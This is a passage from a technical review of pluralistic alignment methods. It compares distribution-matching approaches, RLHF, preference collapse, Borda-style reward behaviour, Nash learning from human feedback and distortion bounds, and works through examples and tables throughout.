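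Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Amazon film reviews, using the star rating as the belief, and their method again got closer to the target than supervised fine-tuning or DPO did. Both datasets came with explicit beliefs, which most preference datasets lack. For those, the researchers suggest inferring beliefs with software that detects the stance of a text, but any bias in the detector would then become part of the target.

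### New groups and new questions

Training one model per country becomes impractical when a developer wants to represent hundreds of groups, many of them with little data. Group Preference Optimization, a method Zhao and colleagues developed in 2023, addresses this problem by leaving the language model unchanged and training the separate prediction module described earlier. The language model converts each survey question, joined to one of its answers, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The module receives some of these lists for one group, together with the share of the group that chose each answer, and predicts the group's shares on other questions. After training on many groups, the module can take a new group's answers to a handful of questions and predict its other answers with no further training.

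Zhao and colleagues tested the module on 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries. Its predictions beat the best alternative by an average of 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. The alternatives included describing the group in the prompt and fine-tuning a language model on each group's answers, which is cross-entropy matching with little data. The module predicts a distribution, so a developer could match a group by drawing answers from that distribution. This works only when somebody has listed the possible answers, as in a survey.

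Later work applied this kind of learning to the language model itself. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks that have many reasonable outputs, including answering surveys, writing poems and drawing random numbers from a distribution. Each training example describes a task and then lists several outputs in random order, usually with an input, such as a survey question, before each output. The loss is cross-entropy on the outputs only.

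When the model predicts the first output in a training example, it has only the description to go on. If the description fits many different people, the best prediction gives each answer a probability that matches how common it is among them. By the second and third outputs, the model has seen how this person answers, so the best prediction is narrower. To make the model learn from earlier outputs as well as descriptions, the method leaves out the description 20% of the time and doesn't score the first output in those cases. Training is a single pass over the data, which limits memorisation.

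Sorensen and colleagues applied this to models from three families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on seven datasets from sources not used in training. The models received only a description and a question. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target, so lower is better. A pretrained model has learned only from raw text, while an instruction-tuned model was also trained to follow requests and be useful in chat.

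| Test | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Mean of all seven datasets and three models | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

The largest differences in the table are between the instruction-tuned models and the other two. Instruction-tuned models were further from the target than pretrained models in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the exception was a synthetic task about random draws. Sorensen and colleagues think this is largely because instruction-tuned models put too much probability on a few answers. A developer who wants a model that matches a population may therefore do better to start from the pretrained version, though companies often do not release it.

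The gains over pretrained models were smaller. Spectrum Tuning reduced the divergence in 10 comparisons, made no significant difference in 10 and increased it in one. These figures understate the practical benefit because they leave out any probability on invalid answers. Sorensen and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 1 before computing the divergence. Pretrained models put only about half their probability on valid answers, and Spectrum Tuning raised this to over 90%.

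The kind of training data mattered as well as the quantity. Training on about 3,900 examples from tasks with a single correct answer gave a mean divergence of 0.111, which is worse than no extra training. The same number of examples from the Spectrum collection gave 0.086, and the full set of 38,800 gave 0.069. Full training also gave 0.069 when it started from the instruction-tuned model instead of the pretrained one. An instruction-tuned model can evidently recover the ability to match a population, but it needs suitable training data to do so.

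Sorensen and colleagues came closest to measuring satisfaction when they asked people whether replies to 200 open-ended prompts were valid. A reply counted as valid if at least three of its four judges accepted it. This is a weak test of satisfaction, since a reply can be acceptable without pleasing anyone much. On one set of 100 prompts, the Gemma model trained with their method produced a larger number of distinct valid replies than the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions did. On the other set it did no better than the pretrained version, partly because its replies often failed to meet requirements such as answering in five words.

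Sorensen and colleagues' models also scored below instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability. The researchers suggest that giving the single best chat reply and matching a distribution may conflict so much that they need separate models. Their experiments don't settle this, but if so, training a model to match a population would limit how capable it can be, as well as changing the probabilities it assigns.

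### Combining models of communities

Another approach gives each community its own model and combines their answers. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues proposed it in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). They fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment on it. A larger language model then reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each answer. The system adds these probabilities together, weighting each community by its share of the population:

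π(y) = Σ_g w_g π_g(y)

Here w_g is community g's weight, such as the proportion of American voters who register as Democrats, and π_g(y) is the larger model's probability of answer y after reading that community's comment. The formula has the same form as the one for a population's true shares. Developers can use it with a commercial model whose internal workings they cannot change, provided the company reveals the model's answer probabilities. They can also add a community later without retraining the other communities' models.

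Even with correct weights, the combined policy can fail to match the population. Suppose that 60% of a population belongs to a community that prefers A to B by 90% to 10%, and the other 40% to a community that prefers B by 60% to 40%. Overall, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of people prefer A. If the larger model reads each community's comment and always gives the answer most of that community's members prefer, the combined policy gives A only 60% of the time. This is a realistic risk, because a single comment can show which answer a community prefers without showing how divided it is. Jo objects more generally that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

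Feng and colleagues tested the approach on two datasets with target distributions, GlobalOpinionQA and a set of moral dilemmas. For the dilemmas, the targets are certainty when a case is clear and an equal split between two actions when it is ambiguous, rather than survey results. On the dilemmas, the mean Jensen-Shannon distance was 16.1% lower than with the best alternative. They report an improvement of at least 10.9% across the two datasets. They also had people compare pairs of replies, but only to evaluate a different mode of the system, which summarises all the comments in one reply. People chose the reply that better reflected pluralistic values, so the win rates don't show which reply they would have preferred to receive.

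Other researchers have since used the system as a baseline. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), for example, compares it with a method designed for medical questions. Spectrum Tuning is a simpler way to achieve a similar goal, because one model can take a description of a population in its prompt.

### Learning from pairwise comparisons

Surveys give a developer shares to match, but most data on how people judge chatbot replies consist of pairwise comparisons. PAL, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, uses these comparisons to learn how users differ. It places each response in an abstract space and gives each user an *ideal point* in the same space. The closer a response is to that point, the more the user likes it. The probability that a user prefers one response to another depends on the difference between the two responses' squared distances from the user's ideal point.

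PAL learns a small number of *prototypes*, which all users share, and describes each user as a weighted mixture of them. For a new user, it keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than learning an ideal point from scratch.

Huang and colleagues wrongly count PAL among the works that replicate a preference distribution, perhaps because of the word "mixture". In PAL, the mixture describes one person's taste, and the weights determine that person's ideal point. Suppose responses lie on a line, with prototypes at 0 and 10. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point at 3. PAL predicts that this user will like a response at 3 best, not that the user will want the response at 0 in 70% of cases and the one at 10 in the rest.

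One could build a matching policy on PAL by drawing a user at random and giving the response closest to that user's ideal point, a form of random dictatorship. But Chen and colleagues did not use their reward functions to train a language model, and a more natural use of PAL is to give each user the response that suits that user.

PAL predicted choices far better than a single shared reward when users differed sharply. In one test, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images and simulated two groups of users who liked different colours. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, against 75.4% for a single reward. On real comparisons of text summaries, however, adding prototypes made almost no difference. Accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to data collection that removes the disagreement PAL could learn from.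 Companies and researchers often give annotators strict rules for choosing between responses, and some keep only annotators who agree with the researchers. In a large dataset of image comparisons, different people had judged the same pair in 12,487 cases and disagreed in only 701.

A later method, introduced by Halpern and colleagues in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, does try to reproduce the population's disagreements, without requiring data on who made which comparison. It learns a set of weighted reward functions. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer A to B, then reward functions with a total weight of 0.7 should score A higher.

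One reward function per person would achieve this perfectly, but a much smaller set gets close. One way to build such a set is to draw k people at random and weight their reward functions equally. If a share p of the population prefers A to B, the share among the k people has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward functions, the expected squared error is therefore at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about 10 percentage points. Some set of 25 must be at least this good, regardless of the population's size. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, unless the computer science conjecture that P and NP differ is false.

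In practice, the procedure builds the set one reward function at a time. It trains the first on the share of annotators who preferred each response, and each later one on the remaining error. In the 70/30 case, a first reward function that ranks A above B overestimates A's share by 0.3, so the second learns to rank B above A. After each addition, the procedure adjusts the weights on all the reward functions to reduce the total error, and here it would settle on 0.7 and 0.3.

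The data must include several people's judgements of the same pair, but many datasets contain only one judgement per pair or only the majority vote. Halpern and colleagues found four suitable datasets, one of which used scores from other models in place of human annotators. The number of judgements per pair limits how precisely anyone can measure calibration. If the true split is 70/30 and four people judge the pair, the observed share has a variance of 0.21/4, so even a perfectly calibrated set would have an average squared error of about 0.05.

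Sets of two to four reward functions beat the theoretical best for a single reward function on prompts outside the training data, and the gains tapered off at around six. This comparison treats a reward function purely as a ranking. If 70% of people prefer A to B, a single ranking that puts A first has a squared error of 0.09, because it implies that everyone prefers A. But a Bradley-Terry reward can represent the same split exactly, with a gap of 0.85 between the scores. The set is more useful for training policies than for predicting votes, because a policy that simply maximised the single reward would always give A, whereas policies trained on the separate reward functions would give different answers.

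To match the population, a developer would train one policy for each reward function and pick one at random, according to the weights, each time a user asks a question. Halpern and colleagues describe this method but did not test it. They used the reward functions to rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they did not measure how often the combined policies would give each reply. They acknowledge that calibrated rewards need not produce calibrated policies, because ordinary training keeps each policy near the reference policy instead of letting it always choose its highest-scoring reply.

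Perfect calibration would not guarantee the right first-choice shares either, because pairwise rates do not determine them. In the earlier example, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Two equally weighted reward functions that rank them B, A, C and C, A, B would be perfectly calibrated, but the resulting policies would give B, nobody's favourite, half the time and never give A. Halpern and colleagues conclude that matching first choices would require richer data, such as people's rankings of several responses or their favourite from a larger set.

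## Training a model to maximise average utility

RLHF trains a policy to score highly on a reward fitted to people's choices, so it is the obvious method for achieving high average utility. Its success depends on how far training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring response, and on whether that response also has the highest average utility.

### The policy that RLHF aims for

Write r(y) for the reward of response y and π_ref for the reference policy. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

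J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − λ KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, scaled by the regularisation weight λ.

The best policy has a simple form. Define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

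J(π) = λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π\*).

Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one.

With two responses, Z cancels out of the odds:

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ).

In the 70/30 example, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.847, so training multiplies the reference odds by (7/3)^(1/λ). The table gives the resulting probability of A for three reference policies.

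| λ | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 90% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 93.2% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 95.5% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 98.0% | 37.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.998% | 99.8% |

With a uniform reference policy and a λ of 1, RLHF matches the population exactly. If the reference policy already gives A 90% of the time, no value of λ works, because training can only raise A's odds. If it gives A 10% of the time, λ would have to be about 0.28. Developers normally use one λ for all prompts, but a model's starting probabilities vary between questions, so there is no reason to expect RLHF to match a population across many questions.

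With a uniform reference policy, average utility in this example is 0.58 at λ = 1 and almost 0.70 at λ = 0.1. A developer who cared only about average utility and trusted the reward completely would make λ as small as possible. In practice the reward model is imperfect, and the penalty stops training from exploiting its errors.

The welfare functions in the first section gave A and B in the ratio (7/3)^(1/s), where s was the aversion to inequality. The factor (7/3)^(1/λ) has the same form, so with a uniform reference policy, λ has the same effect in this example as a concern for the worse-off group, although developers choose λ for other reasons.

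### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat the departure from 70/30 as a bias in the algorithm. They call its extreme form *preference collapse*, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the policy. They write β for the weight called λ here.

In their simplest case, 51% of people prefer one response to a question and 49% prefer the other. The reward gap is only 0.04, but a policy that maximises reward with no penalty always gives the 51% response. With a small penalty (λ = 0.01) and a uniform reference policy, the policy still gives that response 98% of the time.

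The collapse happens even when the rewards represent people's choices perfectly, so a better reward model would not solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues also show that the bias remains when KL is replaced with another measure from the same family, the f-divergences. Stopping training early can limit the collapse, but training still moves the policy towards the wrong optimum.

Always giving the response that 51% of people prefer is the wrong optimum only if the goal is to match the population. If everybody cares equally, this policy maximises average utility. However, it raises average utility only slightly, from 0.5002 under the matching policy to 0.51, and the other 49% never get the answer they want. Preference collapse is hardest to defend on questions where the population is almost evenly split.

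Xiao and colleagues propose a different regulariser. They asked what function of a response's probability, added to its reward, would make the best policy equal the choice probabilities implied by the rewards. This condition gives a differential equation, whose solution is −ln π(y), apart from some less important terms. The new objective is

Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − ln π(y)],

which is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. Its maximum is the policy proportional to exp(r(y)), the same as RLHF with a uniform reference policy and λ = 1. In the 70/30 example, with B's reward set to 0, the objective is 0.85 for always giving A, 1.12 for the coin flip and 1.20 for the matching policy.

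Applying this to a language model is harder because "all responses" includes every possible string of text. Most strings are gibberish, and there are so many that their total probability could be large even if each has a very low probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version of the method, which covers only responses that resemble natural language.

They trained two models with the conditional version and measured the KL divergence between each model and the distribution implied by its reward model. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with the new regulariser, a reduction of about 30%. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68, a reduction of about 41%. Both models still differed noticeably from the distributions implied by their reward models.

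The target in this experiment is the reward model's distribution, so any error in the reward model carries over to the policy. Even a perfect match would reproduce pairwise rates, not first choices. For the 100 residents asked about closing a high street to cars, the pairwise row of the earlier table gives the policy proportional to exp(r(y)).

### Evidence from trained models

The formula describes a fully optimised policy, which real training only approximates. In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues reported initial evidence, from their own experiments and others' work, that standard alignment reduces distributional pluralism. Santurkar and colleagues had already found models that put over 99% of their probability on the most common opinion.

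Two later tests from the previous section support the same conclusion. The Spectrum Tuning experiments found a worse match in instruction-tuned models than in pretrained ones, but instruction tuning combines several stages, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from preference training. Yao and colleagues' DPO result isolates preference training better, because they started from a model already fine-tuned on survey answers. The effect was large, but it was measured with one preference method on small models.

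*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats alignment as a form of voting, also describes how stronger optimisation amplifies majority views and makes responses less varied. Responses may vary less partly because single replies now cover several views, which relates to the later discussion of giving several answers at once.

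### RLHF as a voting rule

A policy that has moved away from the population's shares might have moved towards higher average utility. This would be true if everyone had the same utilities, because Bradley-Terry rewards would recover those utilities up to scale and an additive constant, and the response with the highest reward would also have the highest average utility.

When people disagree, the rewards instead follow the *Borda rule*, named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a response drawn at random from those used in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses by this score. When the fit is as good as possible, a small change to the reward of any response leaves the loss unchanged. This happens only if

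Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where z is a random comparison response and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts a reward gap into a predicted chance of winning. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. As λ approaches 0, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score.

Among the 100 residents, "it depends" beats "yes" 55% of the time and "no" 65% of the time, an average of 60%, compared with 52.5% for "yes" and 37.5% for "no". A model trained by RLHF with a very small λ would therefore always answer "it depends", even though the fewest residents put it first. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses and note the classic criticism that these can be bland.

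Which responses are compared can change which one wins. Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and that everyone always picks the response they rank higher. If all three are drawn equally often for comparison, B has the highest Borda score, because it always beats C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the draws and A and B are drawn equally often, A has the highest score, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Language models also produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues report that adding copies can change the rewards in a similar way.

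The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each response. Real reward models score all responses with shared parameters, which can produce worse rankings. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and others for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. The fitted reward can then rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

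### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) works without a reward. It uses a game in which two policies each produce a response, and the policy whose response a random person prefers wins. The goal is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, a model trains against opponents generated from its earlier versions, usually with a penalty that keeps both players near the reference policy.

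Without the penalty, the solution is a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the example with A, B and C, 60% of people prefer A to each alternative, so NLHF always gives A, however often C appears in the comparisons. It also always gives A in the 70/30 example.

NLHF spreads probability across responses when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the other 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, so each response loses to another. The maximal lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Any response or lottery compared with it wins exactly half the time.

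This is still not a matching policy, since the first-choice shares are 40%, 35% and 25%. B is the second most common first choice but gets the lowest probability. An NLHF policy can therefore give varied answers without representing the population proportionally.

Neither Borda nor NLHF uses utilities directly. In the earlier ranking, where 60% choose A, B, C and 40% choose B, C, A, suppose the larger group gets 1 from A and 0.9 from B, and the smaller group gets 0 from A and 1 from B. B then has an average utility of 0.94, against 0.60 for A, so Borda with equal draws is right to pick B. If the larger group instead gets only 0.1 from B and the smaller group gets 0.8 from A, with the other utilities unchanged, A averages 0.92 and B averages 0.46, so NLHF is right to pick A. The rankings and comparisons are the same in both cases.

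### When comparisons favour the wrong response

People who compare responses don't always pick the one they prefer, and their mistakes contain some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose that 70% of users get utility 0.6 from response A and 0.5 from response B, while 30% get 0 from A and 1 from B. A's average utility is 0.42 and B's is 0.65, so a developer who wants to maximise average utility should have the model always give B.

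Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user picks A with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where the choice sharpness β measures how reliably people pick the response with the higher utility. Over all users, A wins a share

0.7 σ(0.1β) + 0.3 σ(−β)

of the comparisons.

| β | Chance that a user in the 70% picks A | Chance that a user in the 30% picks B | Share of comparisons that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
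| 1 | 52% | 73% | 44.8% |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 61.7% |

Once β exceeds about 9.2, A wins more than half the comparisons. With only two responses, Borda and maximal lotteries both choose whichever response wins more often, so RLHF with a very small λ and NLHF would both choose A and lose more than a third of the available utility.

At low β, the majority chooses almost at random because it barely cares, so the minority's clear preference decides the result. At high β, even a slight preference determines a person's choice, so the comparisons show only how many people prefer each option. More consistent annotators would therefore make the comparisons a worse guide to average utility in this example.

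Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems replace people's separate judgements of a pair of responses with the majority's choice. This turns Borda into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. It also removes the share of people who preferred each response, which a matching method needs. A 70/30 split is recorded as unanimous, and no finite reward gap can fit a unanimous preference.

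Inconsistent choices cause a different problem for matching. At β = 5, 70% of users prefer A, but A wins only 43.8% of comparisons, so Xiao and colleagues' regulariser would push the model towards giving A 43.8% of the time. The regulariser matches how often people choose a response, which equals the share who prefer it only if their choices are reliable.

A β of 9.2 is rather high. At that value, someone with the largest possible utility gap between two responses would pick the worse one about once in 10,000 comparisons. Gölz and colleagues suggest one mistake in 100 as an illustration, which corresponds to a β of about 4.6. With that β, the comparisons in this example correctly favour B.

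Even at 4.6, comparisons from other populations can favour the option with lower average utility. Suppose that 18% of users get 1 from A and 0 from B, while 82% get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. A's average utility is 0.18, more than twice B's 0.082, but B wins 50.4% of the comparisons. The risk is greatest when a small group cares a great deal and everyone else is nearly indifferent.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the same effect inside the reward model. When the reward is linear in a response's features and the data are normally distributed, RLHF recovers a weighted average of users' utilities. The weights depend on the slope of σ, which falls as a user's preference gets stronger, from 0.25 when the user is indifferent to about 0.01 when β times the utility gap is 4.6. An extra unit of utility for a user with a preference that strong therefore has about a twenty-fifth of the effect on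 the choices in the training data that it would have for an indifferent user.

How much this matters depends on how much people differ. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Shirali et al., 2026) finds that pooled RLHF differs from an average of individual choice probabilities by a variance term that depends on how dispersed people's preferences are.

### How much utility a method can lose

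Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by *distortion*:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the method's policy.

They take the worst case over all populations whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and assume the method has unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it might achieve only half of that.

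The idea comes from research on voting. If voters report only which option they prefer, and nothing else is known about their utilities, no deterministic rule for picking a single winner has finite distortion. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) adds that the best random rule for a large electorate ignores the votes and picks an option uniformly at random. Gölz and colleagues get much better guarantees by assuming that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose more reliably when their preferences are stronger.

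If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. At β = 5 this is about 2.53, so a method can guarantee no more than about 39% of the best average utility. At β = 4.6 it is about 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case. For large β it is close to β/2.

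In their proof, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. A small minority gets utility 1 from one response, a, and 0 from every other response. The majority gets 0 from a and a small utility ε from every other response. They choose the size of the minority so that every response wins exactly half its comparisons against every other.

With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the minority is about 2.47% of the population. The average utility of a is then 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the 0.00975 of any other response. But every comparison is equally likely to go either way, and this would be true whichever response had the highest average utility. More data therefore doesn't help identify that response, so a method has to guess, and with many responses it will almost certainly guess wrong.

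The ratio exaggerates how bad this case is. The method loses only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, because almost nobody gets much utility from any response. The earlier example with averages of 0.65 and 0.42 loses 0.23, even though its ratio is only 1.55. Distortion measures the fraction of the available utility that a method might lose, so a developer should also consider how much utility was available.

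Several comparisons from the same person could in principle reveal the special response, because members of the minority would choose it repeatedly. But the bound still applies to any method that, given m responses, assigns a probability of at most 1/m to a response that loses to every other by a majority. Both Borda and maximal lotteries do this, so the extra comparisons would not help RLHF or NLHF in the worst case.

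### Why Nash learning has the better guarantee

NLHF achieves the lowest possible distortion, and the proof is short. By definition, its policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. The number of comparisons a policy wins also limits how low its average utility can be. In the earlier notation for win rate and average utility, any two policies satisfy

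Win(π, π′) − ½ ≤ (β/4) U(π) − (σ(β) − ½) U(π′).

The two coefficients come from the shape of σ. The number β/4 is its steepest slope, which applies to people who are nearly indifferent, and σ(β) − ½ is its average slope between no preference and the strongest possible one. Setting π to the NLHF policy and π′ to the best policy makes the left-hand side at least 0, so

U(best) / U(NLHF) ≤ (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½).

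At β = 5 this is 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, the same as the limit for every method.

RLHF has no such guarantee against the best policy. The table compares the two methods at β = 5, with and without a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. When there is a limit, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy within that limit.

| Setting | Worst-case distortion of NLHF | Worst-case distortion of RLHF |
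|---|---|---|
| No limit on distance from the reference policy | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| KL limit, responses in each pair drawn independently | 2.53 | can grow exponentially with β |
| KL limit, responses in each pair not drawn independently | 2.53 | no upper bound |

These results also apply to the penalty that developers use in practice, because every policy that is optimal for some λ is also optimal for some KL limit. They apply to DPO too, which Gölz and colleagues show is equivalent to RLHF in their model.

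The exponential growth comes from a case with three kinds of response, a, b and c. A small minority gets utility 1 from b and 0 from the others. The majority gets 1 from c, 1/β from a and 0 from b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which usually beats both a and b. But b beats c slightly more often than a does, because the minority prefers b to c, so b gets a higher reward than a.

This would be harmless if the policy could give c, the best response, but the reference policy almost never gives c and the KL limit stops training from changing that. That leaves a and b, and RLHF trains the policy to give b because b has the higher reward. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, a's average utility is about 3 times b's at β = 5 and about 220 times b's at β = 10. NLHF's distortion at β = 10 is at most 5.

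This failure occurs only when the compared responses are very different from those the reference policy produces. In the standard procedure that Xiao and colleagues describe, people compare pairs of responses from the starting model, so the two sets of responses would be similar. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF's distortion can be in that case. A developer who reuses comparisons of other models' responses has more reason to worry about this failure.

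Public leaderboards often use pairs that are not drawn independently. Chatbot Arena, for example, shows people replies from two anonymous models and ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues point out that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and that for some ways of choosing pairs, the top-ranked model could have far lower average utility than another model.

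All these bounds describe worst cases. They show that NLHF protects average utility better when nothing is known about the population, but not that it produces more satisfied users on a typical prompt. Gölz and colleagues treat each prompt separately and assume that everybody has the same β and that the model can represent any policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether one policy can keep the NLHF bound within each group of users.

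### Learning how much people care

A developer can do better than these bounds by collecting different data. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, if utilities are linear in a response's features and some further conditions hold. The developer could then optimise average utility or another welfare function directly. This would require a different method from those above, which pool all comparisons and ignore who made them. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can have a similar benefit.

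*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times, which an annotation website can record without extra effort from annotators. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence for one option or the other and decides when the evidence reaches a boundary. A larger utility gap makes the evidence accumulate faster, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. In the example where 70% barely prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B, the minority would tend to answer sooner, which would reveal the difference in preference strength that a count of the choices misses. The method assumes that everybody has the same boundary. If some annotators are more cautious than others, it would wrongly treat their slower choices as evidence of weak preferences.

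## What each objective costs in theory

The distortion bounds measure the utility that a developer can lose because comparisons don't fully reveal how much people care. If the developer instead knew everyone's utilities and could train any policy exactly, the loss from choosing matching over average utility, or the reverse, would depend only on the population's preferences.

### The utility that matching gives up

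Suppose that each user gets utility 1 from a favourite answer and 0 from every other answer, as in the 70/30 example. Let p_k be the share of users whose favourite is answer k, and let p_1 be the largest share. A policy that always gives the most popular answer has an average utility of p_1. Under matching, the users who favour answer k make up a share p_k of the population and get their favourite with probability p_k, so the average utility is Σ_k p_k². This is the probability that two randomly chosen users have the same favourite. Matching therefore loses

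p_1 − Σ_k p_k².

With two answers, the loss simplifies to (1 − p_1)(2p_1 − 1). It is zero when the population is evenly split, because the answers then tie, and when everyone agrees. It peaks at 0.125 for a 75/25 split. The loss of 0.12 in the 70/30 example is close to this maximum, and the loss is 0.08 for a 90/10 split.

The loss can be larger when there are more answers. For a given p_1, it is greatest when the other users split evenly among the remaining answers. The table shows the worst-case difference between the two average utilities, and their worst-case ratio, for m answers.

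| Answers (m) | Largest loss | Top share at which it occurs | Largest ratio of best utility to matching | Top share at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 75% | 1.21 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.188 | 62.5% | 1.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.225 | 55% | 2.08 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.248 | 50.5% | 5.50 | 10% |

With m possible answers, the largest loss is (1 − 1/m)/4, which is always below 0.25. It approaches 0.25 when about half the population wants A and the rest are split among many other answers. The largest ratio is (√m + 1)/2, which grows without limit as m increases.

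As with distortion, a large ratio doesn't imply a large loss. Suppose that 10% of users favour one answer and the other 90% divide evenly among 99 alternatives. Always giving the most popular answer has an average utility of 0.10, and matching has 0.018. The ratio is 5.5, but the difference is 0.082, less than in the 70/30 example. Maximising also serves this population poorly, because it gives 90% of users no utility, and its total variation from the target is 0.90.

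These figures depend on people getting utility only from their favourite answer. On the survey question about education spending, where 53.8% of respondents chose "a top priority", the formula gives a loss of about 0.125. If respondents also got half as much utility from an answer next to their favourite on the scale, the loss would fall to about 0.08, because many of the non-favourite answers that matching gives them are adjacent ones.

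### The price of fairness

Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020) analyse the same trade-off for public budgets in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*. In their model, a city divides a budget among m projects. Each voter approves of some projects, and the voter's utility is the fraction of the budget spent on those projects. Choosing a policy is the same problem, with answers in place of projects and probabilities in place of fractions of the budget.

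The utilitarian solution is to spend the whole budget on the project with the most approvals. Michorzewski and colleagues ask how much average utility the city must give up to satisfy a weak fairness condition called *individual fair share*. Individual fair share requires that, for each of the n voters, at least 1/n of the budget goes to projects that voter approves.

In the paper's hardest case, each voter approves only one project. Suppose 10 voters approve one popular project and 100 others each approve a different project of their own. Individual fair share requires that each of those 100 projects get at least 1/110 of the budget, which leaves at most 10/110 for the popular one. The best budget under this constraint is therefore the matching budget, which achieves only 18% of the highest possible average utility. In general, with m projects, no rule that satisfies individual fair share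 can guarantee more than 2/√m of the maximum.

This bound is surprising because individual fair share reduces average utility as much as full matching does in this case, even though it is a much weaker condition. It gives a voter the same protection whether one person or a thousand share that voter's views, while matching gives each group influence in proportion to its size.

Stronger fairness conditions also guarantee a minimum average utility. One of them, *average fair share*, requires that if some voters approve a common project, their average utility is at least their share of the electorate. Michorzewski and colleagues first apply it to the supporters of the most popular project. If a_1 of the n voters support it, their total utility is at least a_1²/n. They then set those voters aside and repeat the argument with the most popular project among the rest. The lower bounds add up to a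 sum of squares, like the formula for matching, and with m projects they guarantee at least 2/√m − 2/m of the maximum. With 100 projects, the guarantee is 18% and the upper limit is 20%.

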